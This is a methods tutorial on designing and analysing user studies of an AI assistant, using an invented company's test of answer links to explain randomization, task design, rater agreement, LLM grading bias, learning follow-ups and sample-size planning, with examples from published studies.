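### Four ways to assign people

Suppose that the 48 screening scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.0:

| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
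| People | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Simple randomization, the shuffle of 48 cards described earlier, ignores the scores.

Stratified randomization uses the scores to restrict what chance can do:

1. Rank the 48 people by score, and draw lots to order those with the same score.
2. Divide the list into four sets of 12, from weakest to strongest.
3. In each set, shuffle six "links" cards and six "no links" cards and deal them out.

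Each version then gets six people from every quarter of the ranking. Chance still decides which six.

Matched pairs apply the same idea with the smallest possible groups, two people each. The company ranks the 48 people by score, pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and flips a coin for each pair to decide who gets the links. In 20 of the 24 pairs, both people have the same score, and in the other four the scores differ by one point. Since so many people are tied, the company could order those with the same score by how often they use AI, so that partners are similar in that respect too.

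The next table compares the three methods for these 48 scores. The last column assumes that a one-point difference on the screening test predicts a difference of 0.6 questions on the main test, which follows from a correlation of 0.6 and equal standard deviations on the two tests.

| Method | Typical gap in screening score | Largest possible gap | Typical shift in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple randomization | 0.58 points | 3.17 points | 0.35 questions |
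| Four sets of 12 | 0.21 points | 1.17 points | 0.13 questions |
| Matched pairs | 0.08 points | 0.17 points | 0.05 questions |

Going from no sets to four provides most of the benefit. Pairs reduce the typical shift by only another 0.08 questions, and if one participant drops out, their partner no longer has a match.

This works only if the company has every score before it assigns anyone. When people arrive one at a time, researchers can still stratify by shuffling small blocks, for example two "links" and two "no links" cards for every four strong readers. But a recruiter who knows the block size and has seen two "links" and one "no links" can work out that the next card is "no links", and could choose whom to admit accordingly. *OxMaR*, which presents free software for assigning participants, warns that small blocks may be predictable unless researchers keep assignments well hidden. Varying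 the block size makes the next card harder to predict.

Stratification also stops working when it uses too many characteristics. Three levels of screening score, two of AI use and two of subject background make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sets, with an average of four people in each. Some sets would have one person or none, which is too few to divide between the groups. *Small samples and increased variability* makes the same point about small exercise trials. However, characteristics left out of the stratification can end up unbalanced, especially in small studies. In simulations in *Randomization in substance abuse clinical trials*, such characteristics were much less balanced with 66 participants than with 264.

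Minimization handles both problems. It gives the first participants a version at random, and then compares each newcomer with the people already assigned. Suppose that 14 people have joined the study, seven in each group, and the 15th is a strong reader who uses AI daily and has no background in the subject. The company counts the earlier participants who share each characteristic:

| Characteristic | With links | Without links |
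|---|---|---|
| Strong reader | 3 | 2 |
| Uses AI daily | 5 | 3 |
| No subject background | 4 | 5 |

If the newcomer gets the links, the counts become 4 and 2, 6 and 3, and 5 and 5, and the differences add up to 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. If the newcomer doesn't get the links, the counts become 3 and 3, 5 and 4, and 4 and 6, and the differences add up to 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The newcomer should probably join the group without links, because that leaves the groups more balanced. To keep the assignment unpredictable, the software can choose the more balanced option with a probability of, say, 80%.

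*Improving the efficiency of drug resistant tuberculosis treatment trials* reports that, in simulated trials with 110 participants, minimization reduced the median imbalance to 4, from 11.5 with simple randomization. According to *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials*, minimization also balances groups better than stratification, especially in small trials, and the advantage lasts until a trial has more than 1,000 patients. But minimization requires someone to enter each participant's characteristics correctly before the software can assign a version.

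The invented company can test all 48 people in advance and cares mainly about one score, so it uses stratified randomization with four sets of 12. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying studies with fewer than 500 people. It also recommends recording which software made the assignment, who ran it, and the random seed (the starting number that lets others reproduce the draw).

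### Why chance should make the final choice

A careful person could also sort the 48 people into groups by hand until the average scores matched. Amanlou and colleagues did something similar in their statistics course at the University of Tehran. They compared how much students learned when they practiced without an LLM, with unrestricted use of one, or with the same LLM and rules for using it, such as asking for hints instead of answers. All students worked under the same conditions in the first week, which 50 of the 57 enrolled students completed. The researchers combined those 50 students' first practice and quiz scores and used what they call "stratified manual balancing" to spread strong, average and weak students over groups of 17, 17 and 16.

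If a researcher decides which of two students with equal scores gets the LLM, the choice may depend on traits the scores don't measure, such as motivation. Suppose two students both scored 70, and one has already emailed to ask when the LLM will be available. The researcher may put that student in the LLM group without noticing the bias. After a dozen such choices, the groups would have equal scores but differ in motivation. A coin flip would balance the scores just as well without favoring the keen student. The confidence interval also depends on random assignment, which is missing when a person chooses.

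Nothing suggests that Amanlou and colleagues favored a group, but readers can't rule it out. The researchers also analyzed only 37 students, in groups of 13, 12 and 12, because the others had missed too much of the course. They then moved four students between the two LLM groups based on how those students had used the LLM. On the fourth quiz, which students took without help, the group with rules scored 23 points out of 100 more than the group without an LLM, with an interval from 5 to 39. The group with rules had averaged lower on both measures in the first week, so higher initial measured ability doesn't explain its lead. Differences in motivation could, especially since the final groups depended partly on how students behaved. Amanlou and colleagues therefore describe their findings as associations and don't claim that the rules caused the difference.

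Matching can mislead even more when the two groups come from different pools. Suppose the company gives the links to existing customers, whose mean screening score is 7, and recruits the baseline group from the public, whose mean is 5. To make the groups comparable, it picks 24 people from each pool who scored exactly 6.

The groups look identical, but a score is partly luck. The reliability of a test, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. Verí reports an estimate of 0.71 for the 12-question AI test, so 0.7 is plausible for a short test. The expected true ability of someone who scores $x$ and comes from a pool with mean $\mu$ is

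$$\mu + \rho(x - \mu).$$

For people who scored 6, the estimated true score is 7 + 0.7 × (6 − 7) = 6.3 for customers and 5 + 0.7 × (6 − 5) = 5.7 for members of the public. On average, the customers who scored 6 were a little unlucky and the members of the public who did so were a little lucky. On the next test, each group's average moves back toward the average of its own pool, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The customers would lead by 0.6 points before anyone had used a link. If a point of true ability is worth 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 questions on the main test, this creates a false benefit of about half a question.

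Random assignment within a single pool avoids the problem, because good and bad luck on the screening test are equally likely in both groups. Regression to the mean still affects studies that admit only low scorers. These participants will tend to score higher on a second test even if nothing has helped them, so such a study should compare the groups with each other and not with their own earlier scores.

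### Checking the result

In a randomized study, it makes little sense to test whether the groups' screening scores differ significantly, though researchers often do and take a non-significant result as proof that the groups are balanced. The test assesses whether chance could have produced the gap, and the researchers already know that it did. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* quotes the statistician Douglas Altman, who wrote in 1985 that "such a procedure is clearly absurd". CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting medical trials, advises against such tests, according to *Testing for baseline differences in randomized controlled trials*. They remain common, and *The Enduring Table 1 Fallacy* found no decline in their use in trials published in anesthesiology and pain journals.

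A non-significant result is also weak evidence of balance, because small studies can miss large gaps. With 24 people per group, a gap of half a standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.09, which most researchers would call non-significant. Yet that gap could raise or lower the apparent benefit of the links by 0.6 questions. With 12 per group, a gap has to exceed 0.85 standard deviations to be significant.

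In the statistics course, for example, tests for differences between the three groups gave p-values of 0.84 for the first practice assignment and 0.51 for the first quiz, with 37 students in the analysis. But the largest gap between two groups was 0.47 standard deviations, on the first quiz, where students without an LLM averaged 66.9 and those with unrestricted use averaged 56.7. If that quiz correlates at 0.6 with later results, the gap would give the group without an LLM an advantage of about 0.28 standard deviations on those results. Amanlou and colleagues report both the tests and the gap, but readers need the gap to judge how much the starting difference could matter.

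The invented company should therefore skip the test and publish each group's mean and standard deviation on the screening test, along with how often its members use AI. If a large gap appears despite the stratification, the company should first check for a mistake in the assignment, such as a mislabeled list. It shouldn't redraw the groups just because it dislikes the result, unless it set a rule for doing so in advance.

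## Designing and scoring the tasks

After forming its two groups, the hypothetical company has to write its 12 multiple-choice questions and 2 open-ended tasks. In this example, its report compares ways to protect a coastal town from floods.

Multiple-choice questions need no judgment to score, and they give the company 12 small measurements of each reader in about half an hour. But readers can guess, or paste a question and its options into the assistant and copy the reply. Open-ended tasks are closer to real use, since people who consult a flood report usually have to write or decide something afterwards. But these tasks take longer, so the company gets only two scores per person, and each score depends partly on who rates it.

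Suppose the links raise multiple-choice scores by 0.5 standard deviations and open-ended scores by 0.2. With 24 people per version, the 95% interval around each effect is about ±0.58 standard deviations, so the true effects may well be the same. These results wouldn't be enough to conclude that links help people find facts but not write.

If a larger study confirmed a gain only on multiple-choice questions, the reason might be that the links take readers to single passages. Most multiple-choice questions require only one passage, while a memo has to combine several. If the gain appeared only on the open-ended tasks, the company should check whether the multiple-choice questions were so easy that both groups got nearly all of them right. It should also check whether raters rewarded something in the answers that came from the links, such as page references.

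### Guessing and blank answers

A reader who guesses on all 12 questions gets 12 × 1/4 = 3 right on average, and about 5% of such readers get six or more. The standard correction subtracts an estimate of the lucky guesses:

$$S = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

A multiple-choice score corrected for guessing is $R - W/(k-1)$, where $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $k$ the number of options per question. With four options, blind guessing produces on average three wrong answers for every right one, so the formula subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. A reader with 8 right and 4 wrong gets 8 − 4/3 = 6.7, and a reader with 3 right and 9 wrong gets 0. The formula subtracts too little for people who can rule out some options before guessing.

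If everyone answers every question, correcting for guessing leaves the effect size at 0.5, because it raises both the gap between the groups (from 1.0 to 1.33 questions) and the standard deviation (from 2.0 to 2.67). The correction matters when people leave blanks. Suppose readers in one group run out of time and leave their last four questions blank, while readers in the other group guess at theirs. Without the correction, the guessers gain one point on average, as much as the links are expected to add. The company should tell everyone to answer every question and warn them shortly before time runs out.

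Another format makes it harder to guess correctly. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) wrote questions with four options, any number of which could be correct. Someone who flips a coin for each option has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

### Why six questions are too few

A short test has low reliability, because luck accounts for much of the variation in its scores. To estimate the reliability, the company can split its 12 questions into two halves of six and correlate readers' scores on the halves. If the correlation is 0.4, that is the reliability of a six-question test. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test $m$ times as long:

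$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Doubling the test to 12 questions raises its reliability to 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57. The formula assumes that the added questions are as good as the old ones and that participants don't get tired.

Random noise doesn't change the average gap between two groups, but it spreads the scores out, and so the effect size shrinks:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho}$$

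A true effect of 0.5 appears as about 0.32 on the six-question test and 0.38 on the 12-question test. With 24 questions it would be 0.43, so a second doubling helps less than the first. The effect of 0.5 that the company hopes to find (a difference of one question divided by a standard deviation of 2.0) already includes this noise. Measured against true ability, it would be 0.5 / √0.57 = 0.66.

### How hard the tasks should be

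No assistant could improve readers' scores if they could already answer every question without help. If the assistant could answer every question by itself, readers who copied its replies would score 12 out of 12 with or without links. The company therefore needs a set of questions that neither readers nor the assistant can fully answer alone. On a four-option test, an average score halfway between guessing (3 out of 12) and perfection leaves room for scores to rise or fall. That halfway score is 7.5, which is midway between the invented group means of 7.0 and 8.0.

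A pilot can sort the questions by who gets them right.

| | Assistant is right | Assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most readers can find the answer alone | Too easy to separate the groups | Tests whether the assistant misleads readers |
| Few readers can find the answer alone | Tests whether readers use good help | Tests whether checking the source leads readers to the answer |

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked how hard their tasks were for both people and models. Their 243 participants, mostly computer science students, wrote code with help from one of seven models or with none. The researchers designed 17 tasks and made sure that no model in the study could solve all of them, so that participants wouldn't just accept every suggestion. They also piloted the tasks on themselves and volunteers, and confirmed that an experienced programmer could finish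 each one in under 20 minutes.

To make the tasks hard for models, the researchers included benchmark problems that GPT-3.5 had failed and avoided textbook exercises that the models had probably seen in training. For the data tasks, they showed only an input table and the desired output table, so participants had to work out the steps between them before they could ask for code. In one such task, the new first column was a running total of the old one, each value in the second column was one higher than before, and the third column was the sum of two old columns.

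The strongest model in that study was GPT-4o. A current model would very probably work out all three rules from the two tables. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. Scores have also risen on ordinary course material. Stamatakis and colleagues gave two models 70 questions from a university lecture, along with the lecture slides. GPT-4o answered 69% fully correctly, averaged over several prompts, and the newer GPT-5.2 answered 85%.

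Models still have room to improve on longer pieces of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) took tasks from their own jobs at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and gave them to models. The best models met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. Such tasks are difficult partly because the model has to gather the context itself. Tasks about the invented company can require this on a smaller scale, by asking about figures that two chapters of the report state differently, or about a chart whose footnote changes its meaning.

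Choosing questions that the assistant gets wrong inflates the measured benefit of links. In the invented study, the assistant alone answers 9 of the 12 questions correctly. Suppose that links save readers from one in three of its mistakes and help in no other way. On the test, links then add 3 × 1/3 = 1 correct answer per reader. If the assistant errs on only 5% of customers' questions, the same links add 12 × 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.2 correct answers per 12 questions. The company should report the assistant's error rates on the test and in ordinary use together, or people who read the result will overestimate the benefit fivefold.

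When Stamatakis and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's answers and explanations helped students, they deliberately included questions that the model had answered wrongly. The answers generally did not improve students' scores. The result might have been better if they had included only questions the model answered correctly, but the study would not have shown what happens when the AI is wrong.

### Making participants ask their own questions

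In the Oxford medical study, people had trouble deciding what to tell the model. A participant who pastes a complete question into the chat window doesn't have to make that decision.

Asking participants not to copy the questions into the assistant isn't enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tested an assistant for business software that adapted its answers to the user's expertise. Participants answered questions from the software's certification exams, once with this assistant and once with the ordinary one. The instructions told them to "avoid copying the questions directly into the AI assistant", but novices often sent the exam questions word for word. The researchers think novices didn't know enough to break the questions down. Copying may therefore be most common among the people who most need help, and it can distort a comparison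 of novices with experts.

Task wording can make copying less useful. Compare two versions of an invented question:

- "Which input has the largest effect on the estimated cost of the sea wall?"
- "The town wants to update the cost of the sea wall but can afford to re-measure only one thing. What should it re-measure?"

The first is a ready-made prompt. The second makes the reader work out what to look for, although a strong model could probably answer it if someone pasted it in. It is more reliable to spread the task over several items, such as a letter from a resident, a map and a price list, so that no single piece of text contains the whole question. Mozannar and colleagues also kept the task description out of the model's input unless the participant typed it in, because in real work the model isn't given a description of what the programmer is trying to do.

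The company could also block copying, but that changes how people use an assistant. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) taught beginners to program in a laboratory and gave some of them a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. During the first experiment, they noticed that the laboratory's software blocked copy and paste. Three weeks later, they repeated the experiment with copying enabled. Participants now sent the chatbot an average of 7.7 messages each, up from 4.5, and asked for a solution in 64% of them, up from 42%. The frequency of requests for explanations did not change significantly. The two experiments had different participants, but they came from the same pool and followed the same procedure, so the ability to copy is the most likely cause.

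Whether to stop participants from pasting the task into the assistant depends on how the real work begins. A customer who receives written questions by email will paste them, so preventing this would make the study unrealistic. Most readers of the flood report start with a concern they haven't written down. The company therefore displays the tasks as text that participants can't select, and logs how closely each message resembles the question in case they retype it.

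Researchers can also ask participants how they reached each answer. After every exam question, Li and colleagues had participants say whether they had known the answer, guessed it, received it directly from the assistant or worked it out from the assistant's response. Excluding answers they already knew, participants received 47% directly from the ordinary assistant and worked out 18%. With the adapted assistant, they received 23% directly and worked out 35%. Scores on the questions for which people used the assistant differed much less, at 58% with the ordinary assistant and 62% with the adapted one. These numbers are rough because the analysis included only 13 people, but the adapted assistant may have changed how people worked, which the scores alone would not have shown.

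### Time limits and parallel sets

The time limit should match the pressure that real users are under, because it affects what kind of help is useful. Participants in the certification study had 10 minutes for eight questions, or 75 seconds each. They found the adapted assistant's answers slightly harder to understand, and its answers for novices were longer. Four novices who later compared pairs of answers without time pressure preferred the adapted answer in 79% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the quality they were rating. A longer limit might therefore have produced a different result.

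A session that is too short can also hide a gain. Mozannar and colleagues gave people 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as they could, and let them skip a task after 10 minutes so that nobody got stuck. Participants completed 3.6 tasks on average. People without an LLM took an average of 400 seconds per task, and those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less. Yet no model significantly raised the number of tasks completed, perhaps because the session was too short for the time saved to add up to another task. Recording the time for each task reveals differences that are too small to show up in the number of tasks finished.

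A pilot can set the time limit for the tasks about the invented company. If nine out of ten pilot readers finish the multiple-choice questions in 30 minutes, then 30 minutes is a reasonable limit for those questions, with another 15 minutes for each open-ended task.

Many studies need more than one set of tasks of equal difficulty. Li and colleagues began with 24 certification questions. Two experts rated how hard each one was, and the researchers drew two sets of eight with the same number of questions at each difficulty level. The experts' final ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.899, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This alpha does not measure how well two experts would agree independently, because the experts had already discussed their differences and the researchers had removed questions on which they still disagreed.

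Pilot scores are better evidence of difficulty than expert ratings, since experts can misjudge what novices find hard. Either way, the company should assign the task sets at random, as Mozannar and colleagues did with five overlapping sets. A harder set then adds noise but doesn't bias the comparison between versions of the assistant.

### Rubrics and raters

A rubric is a list of what earns points. In one of the invented open-ended tasks, a council member asks whether the town should build a higher sea wall, and the participant writes a reply of up to 200 words. The rubric has 10 points:

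| The reply | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the report's recommendation and the condition attached to it | 2 |
| Gives the estimated cost, including its range | 2 |
| Names two drawbacks that the report mentions | 2 |
| Explains that the estimate relies on only ten years of tide data | 2 |
| Contains nothing that contradicts the report | 2 |

Specific criteria like these depend less on the grader's taste than a 0-to-10 score for "quality of argument". The rubric must not give points for the feature being tested. If it rewarded replies that cite a page, the group with links would almost automatically score higher, even if its replies were no more accurate.

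The company hides the version behind each reply from its raters, as it did when checking the assistant's own answers, by removing passage numbers and link text and labeling the replies randomly. Afterwards, it asks each rater to guess the version behind every reply. A rater who can't tell the versions apart should guess right for about 24 of 48 replies. If a rater gets 36 right, the replies contained clues.

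Two raters score every reply independently, after practicing on replies from the pilot. Simply counting how often they agree can mislead, because two people who say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose that the raters judge whether each of 48 replies mentions the tide data:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 26 | 6 |
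| Rater A: no | 4 | 12 |

They agree on 38 of 48 replies, so the observed agreement is $p_o = 0.79$. Rater A says "yes" to 32 replies and rater B to 30. If they did so independently of each other, they would agree on a share

$$p_e = \frac{32}{48} \times \frac{30}{48} + \frac{16}{48} \times \frac{18}{48} = 0.54.$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.79 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.55$$

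That is too low, and the raters should find out where they read the criterion differently. If they had instead both said "yes" to 44 replies and disagreed on the other four, with each rater saying "no" to two, they would have agreed 92% of the time, but kappa would have been slightly below zero. The criterion would then be useless for comparing the groups, because nearly every reply would contain the fact and the raters would not agree on any that lacked it.

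For total scores, researchers often measure agreement between raters with an intraclass correlation, or ICC. The common "absolute agreement" form of the ICC is lower when one rater always gives two points more than the other, while an ordinary correlation is unaffected. The average of two raters' scores is more reliable than either rater's scores alone, and the Spearman–Brown formula applies here too. If one rater's reliability is 0.6, the reliability of the average is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75.

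A third task would help more than a third rater, because more raters can't make up for having only two tasks. If readers' results on the two tasks correlate at 0.3 even with perfect rating, the total score has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.46, and a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations appears as 0.34.

### Grading by a model

Two raters would have to score 96 replies each, so the company may want to have an LLM score them instead. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), researchers found that LLMs graded more generously than people and couldn't be relied on to measure a student's performance accurately. If a model raised everyone's scores by the same amount, the comparison between groups wouldn't be affected unless many scores reached the maximum.

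A preference for AI-written text is more dangerous. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which LLMs rated their own writing above that of other models, though part of the difference may have been because their writing was better. Stronger models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

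In a user study, this preference can make an assistant appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose a model grader adds one point out of 10 to replies that consist mostly of the assistant's own words. If 60% of people with an assistant hand in such replies, and 10% of the control group do so after secretly using AI, the grader adds half a point to the difference between the groups' average scores. Comparing links with no links is safer because both groups use the same model, but the links may change how much people copy.

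Researchers should compare a model grader with human raters before trusting it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs labeled the messages people wrote to an assistant while solving board-game puzzles. A person also coded 150 of these messages without seeing the models' labels. The panel of models and the person agreed almost perfectly about which messages asked for a solution (kappa 0.94) but less well about which ones contained the participant's own reasoning (0.62). On the reasoning label, the three models agreed with one another at 0.75 and 0.81 in the study's two experiments. Models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement with one another doesn't prove that they are right.

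The invented company could use a model from a different developer as an extra rater for factual criteria, such as whether the reply gives the cost range. It should rely on human raters for the main result.

### What the raters can see

Even careful human raters can reach the wrong conclusion if they lack information. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used several kinds of evidence to judge the same assistance at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have less training than doctors, examined patients and wrote care plans. An LLM commented on each plan, which the health worker could then revise. A physician independently examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the two versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

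Three physicians from a university and its teaching hospital also judged some of the plans. Again, they didn't know which plans had involved the LLM, but they saw only written notes. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

| Source of evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Health workers | Found the LLM's feedback helpful |
| Academic physicians, reading the notes | Rated the revised plans higher |
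| On-site physicians, who had examined the patient | Saw little or no improvement |
| Laboratory tests | Mixed, with no significant rise in detected cases |

The health workers revised their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They dropped some malaria tests that came back negative, which was an improvement, but added negative tests for the other two conditions.

Abaluck and colleagues point out that a reviewer who sees only the record can judge whether it is consistent, but not what the health worker overlooked or left out. The LLM had the same limitation because it worked from the health worker's notes. Its advice could make a plan look more thorough without making it fit the patient better. The on-site physicians may have favored plans that resembled their own, but the laboratory results also gave little sign of better care. The academic physicians' ratings are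 therefore the least convincing evidence of benefit.

For the company, the flood report takes the place of the patient. A rater who hasn't read it may prefer a fluent reply with a wrong cost estimate to a clumsy one with the right estimate. Raters should know the report well and check every figure in a reply against it.

The clinic study also shows how easily blinding can fail. Because of a software error, physicians in the first weeks always saw the original plan first. The researchers fixed the software and analyzed the physicians' ratings from only the later 491 of the 660 visits. A test with a few dummy plans could have caught the mistake before the first patient arrived.

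### What people can do afterwards

All of these scores measure what people achieve with the assistant. How well they do later without it is a separate outcome, and Bergh and colleagues showed in their programming study that one can improve while the other gets worse.

Researchers measure it by taking the assistant away and giving participants new tasks that require the same knowledge. In both experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, participants took a 20-question programming test, spent 45 minutes on a course with practice questions, and then took a second test on the same topics. They could use the chatbot only during the course. The table shows the average number of correct answers in the experiment that allowed copy and paste, which had 69 participants.

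| | With chatbot | Without chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Practice questions | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Second test | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Improvement between tests | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The chatbot group solved 3.7 more practice questions. It also scored two questions higher on the second test, but it had already been ahead on the first test, before anyone used the chatbot. It improved by only 0.8 questions more than the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. With groups of roughly equal size, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 2.5, so the experiment rules out neither a small loss nor a useful gain. Without the first test, the benefit would have looked more than twice as large.

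In their puzzle study, Li and colleagues measured a narrower skill more precisely. People who weren't skilled at Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs, played the end of a game against a computer. The researchers let 111 of them consult an assistant based on GPT-5.5, which had been given the best next move, while the other 100 had no assistant. Everyone then played two more endings without help. These called for similar strategies but had different best first moves, so nobody could reuse a memorized answer.

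Participants who played with the assistant finished with 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those who played alone. In the later games, the assistant group's advantage was 0.25 discs (interval −0.58 to 1.09). Even the upper end of that interval is less than a fifth of the original 5.8-disc gain. Among people who had used the assistant, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it.

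How people used the assistant predicted how well they did afterwards better than whether they had it. Participants who often explained their own reasoning to it did better, and those who often asked for the next move did worse. But the researchers didn't assign people to these habits, and people who think hard about the board may be more likely to talk about it.

The company can decide about the links without a follow-up test, because customers will still have the assistant. If it wanted to advertise that links help people understand a report, it would need one, and could add six new questions at the end for readers to answer without the assistant or the report. Six questions would give only an imprecise measure, and they wouldn't show how much people remember a week later.

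### Workload and satisfaction

Two versions that lead to equal scores may differ in how much effort they take to use. Researchers usually measure this with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own success, effort and frustration. On a usability questionnaire, people rate how easy the tool was to use. If readers with links scored the same as readers without them but found the work much less tiring, the company might have a good reason to keep the links.

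In the certification study, participants rated the adapted assistant as more mentally demanding (5.31 against 5.00) but felt slightly less time pressure with it (4.69 against 4.85). Differences this small among 13 people could easily be due to chance. The ratings are more useful for suggesting what to look for in the logs, such as long answers that people didn't have time to read.

Participants' own ratings and estimates can't replace tests and timing, because they can differ from measured performance. After the unassisted Othello games, people who had earlier used the assistant rated their success higher than those who hadn't (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale), although the two groups had played about equally well. Lehmann and colleagues' chatbot users overestimated how much they had learned. In Mozannar and colleagues' programming experiment, people rated CodeLlama-34b less helpful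 than the smaller CodeLlama-7b (3.3 against 4.2 out of 10), even though they finished tasks faster with the larger model. Some had complained about slow responses and suggestions that ignored their existing code.

The timing of a questionnaire affects the answers. Participants in the puzzle study learned how well they had played only after they had filled in the NASA-TLX, because knowing the result could change how hard the task seemed. The questions about the assistant were in a separate browser tab, since people may be more polite about a program when it displays the questions itself. The company can do the same, giving participants the NASA-TLX after each type of task and a few questions about the assistant at the end.

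## Setting the sample size and the analysis in advance

The invented company has 48 participants, 24 for each version of its assistant. That is a common size for a user study. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the median user study at venues such as CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, had 20 participants, and three quarters had at most 46.

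A sample size that is common in a field can still be too small. The median study in health professions education has 25 participants, and only about one in five studies could reliably detect even a large effect, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026).

The right sample size depends on how large an effect the company wants to detect. A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and the usual target is 80%.

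### From effect size to number of people

If scores are in standard deviations, the true difference between the versions is $d$. With $n$ people per group, the observed difference varies around $d$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which statisticians call its standard error. The result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to reach that point, $d$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. Therefore

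$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

Detecting an effect of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.8 requires 25. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 393 per group.

The formula gives slightly too few people because it treats the standard deviation as known, while the company has to estimate it from its data. The exact numbers are 64 and 26. For groups of fewer than about 30 people, Naqvi and colleagues recommend the exact calculation, which free software such as G*Power performs.

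With 24 people per group, the smallest effect that the company can detect with 80% power is $\sqrt{15.7/24} = 0.81$, or 0.83 by the exact method, which is more than 1.6 questions out of 12. If the links produce the one-question gain that the company hopes for (d = 0.5), the study has only about a 40% chance of detecting it.

A significant result would also overstate the gain, because the observed gain has to reach about 1.16 questions to be significant and the true gain is 1.0. If many companies ran this study, the significant results would show an average gain of about 1.6 questions. For this reason, Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper bounds, especially in fields where most studies are small.

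### Which effect to plan for

The company should plan for the smallest gain that would affect its decision. Suppose it decides that a gain of less than one question in 12 wouldn't justify the cost of the links. It then needs 126 people in total, or 140 (126 / 0.9) if it expects one in ten to drop out.

An effect of 0.5 may still be optimistic. According to Naqvi and colleagues, effects in health professions education are typically 0.7 to 1.0 when researchers compare teaching with no teaching, but often only 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two active methods. Testing an assistant against the same assistant without links is more like comparing two active methods. If the true effect is 0.3, a study with 63 people per group has only about 40% power, and the company would need 175 per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for 0.3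 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks of its own.

A small pilot can't estimate the effect size reliably enough to set the sample size. With ten people per group, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.45 standard deviations, so a true effect of 0.5 could easily appear as 0.95 or 0.05. The formula would then give a sample size of 18 people per group or more than 6,000. A pilot is better for estimating how widely scores vary and how many people drop out.

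Calculating power from a study's own result isn't useful. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave the same 12 tasks to 20 people who knew the database language SQL. Ten wrote queries by hand, and ten used a GPT-4o tool that translated ordinary English into SQL. The tool's users were 0.89 standard deviations faster. Ipeirotis and Zheng calculate that the study had 47% power to detect an effect of that size, and that 21 people per group would have given 80%.

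Naqvi and colleagues object that power calculated after a study adds nothing to the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, and the p-value here was close to 0.05. The estimate of 21 people also relies on an effect that such a small study may have exaggerated. Ipeirotis and Zheng's other estimate, 64 per group for an effect of 0.5, doesn't have this problem.

Reporting the smallest effect that the sample could have detected is more informative, because that effect doesn't depend on the result. *Bloom* (2025), a study of how LLMs can support behavior change, reports that its 54 participants were enough to detect an effect of at least 0.78 between conditions, or an improvement of at least 0.39 within the same people. The paper concludes that the study was too small to detect small or moderate differences between conditions.

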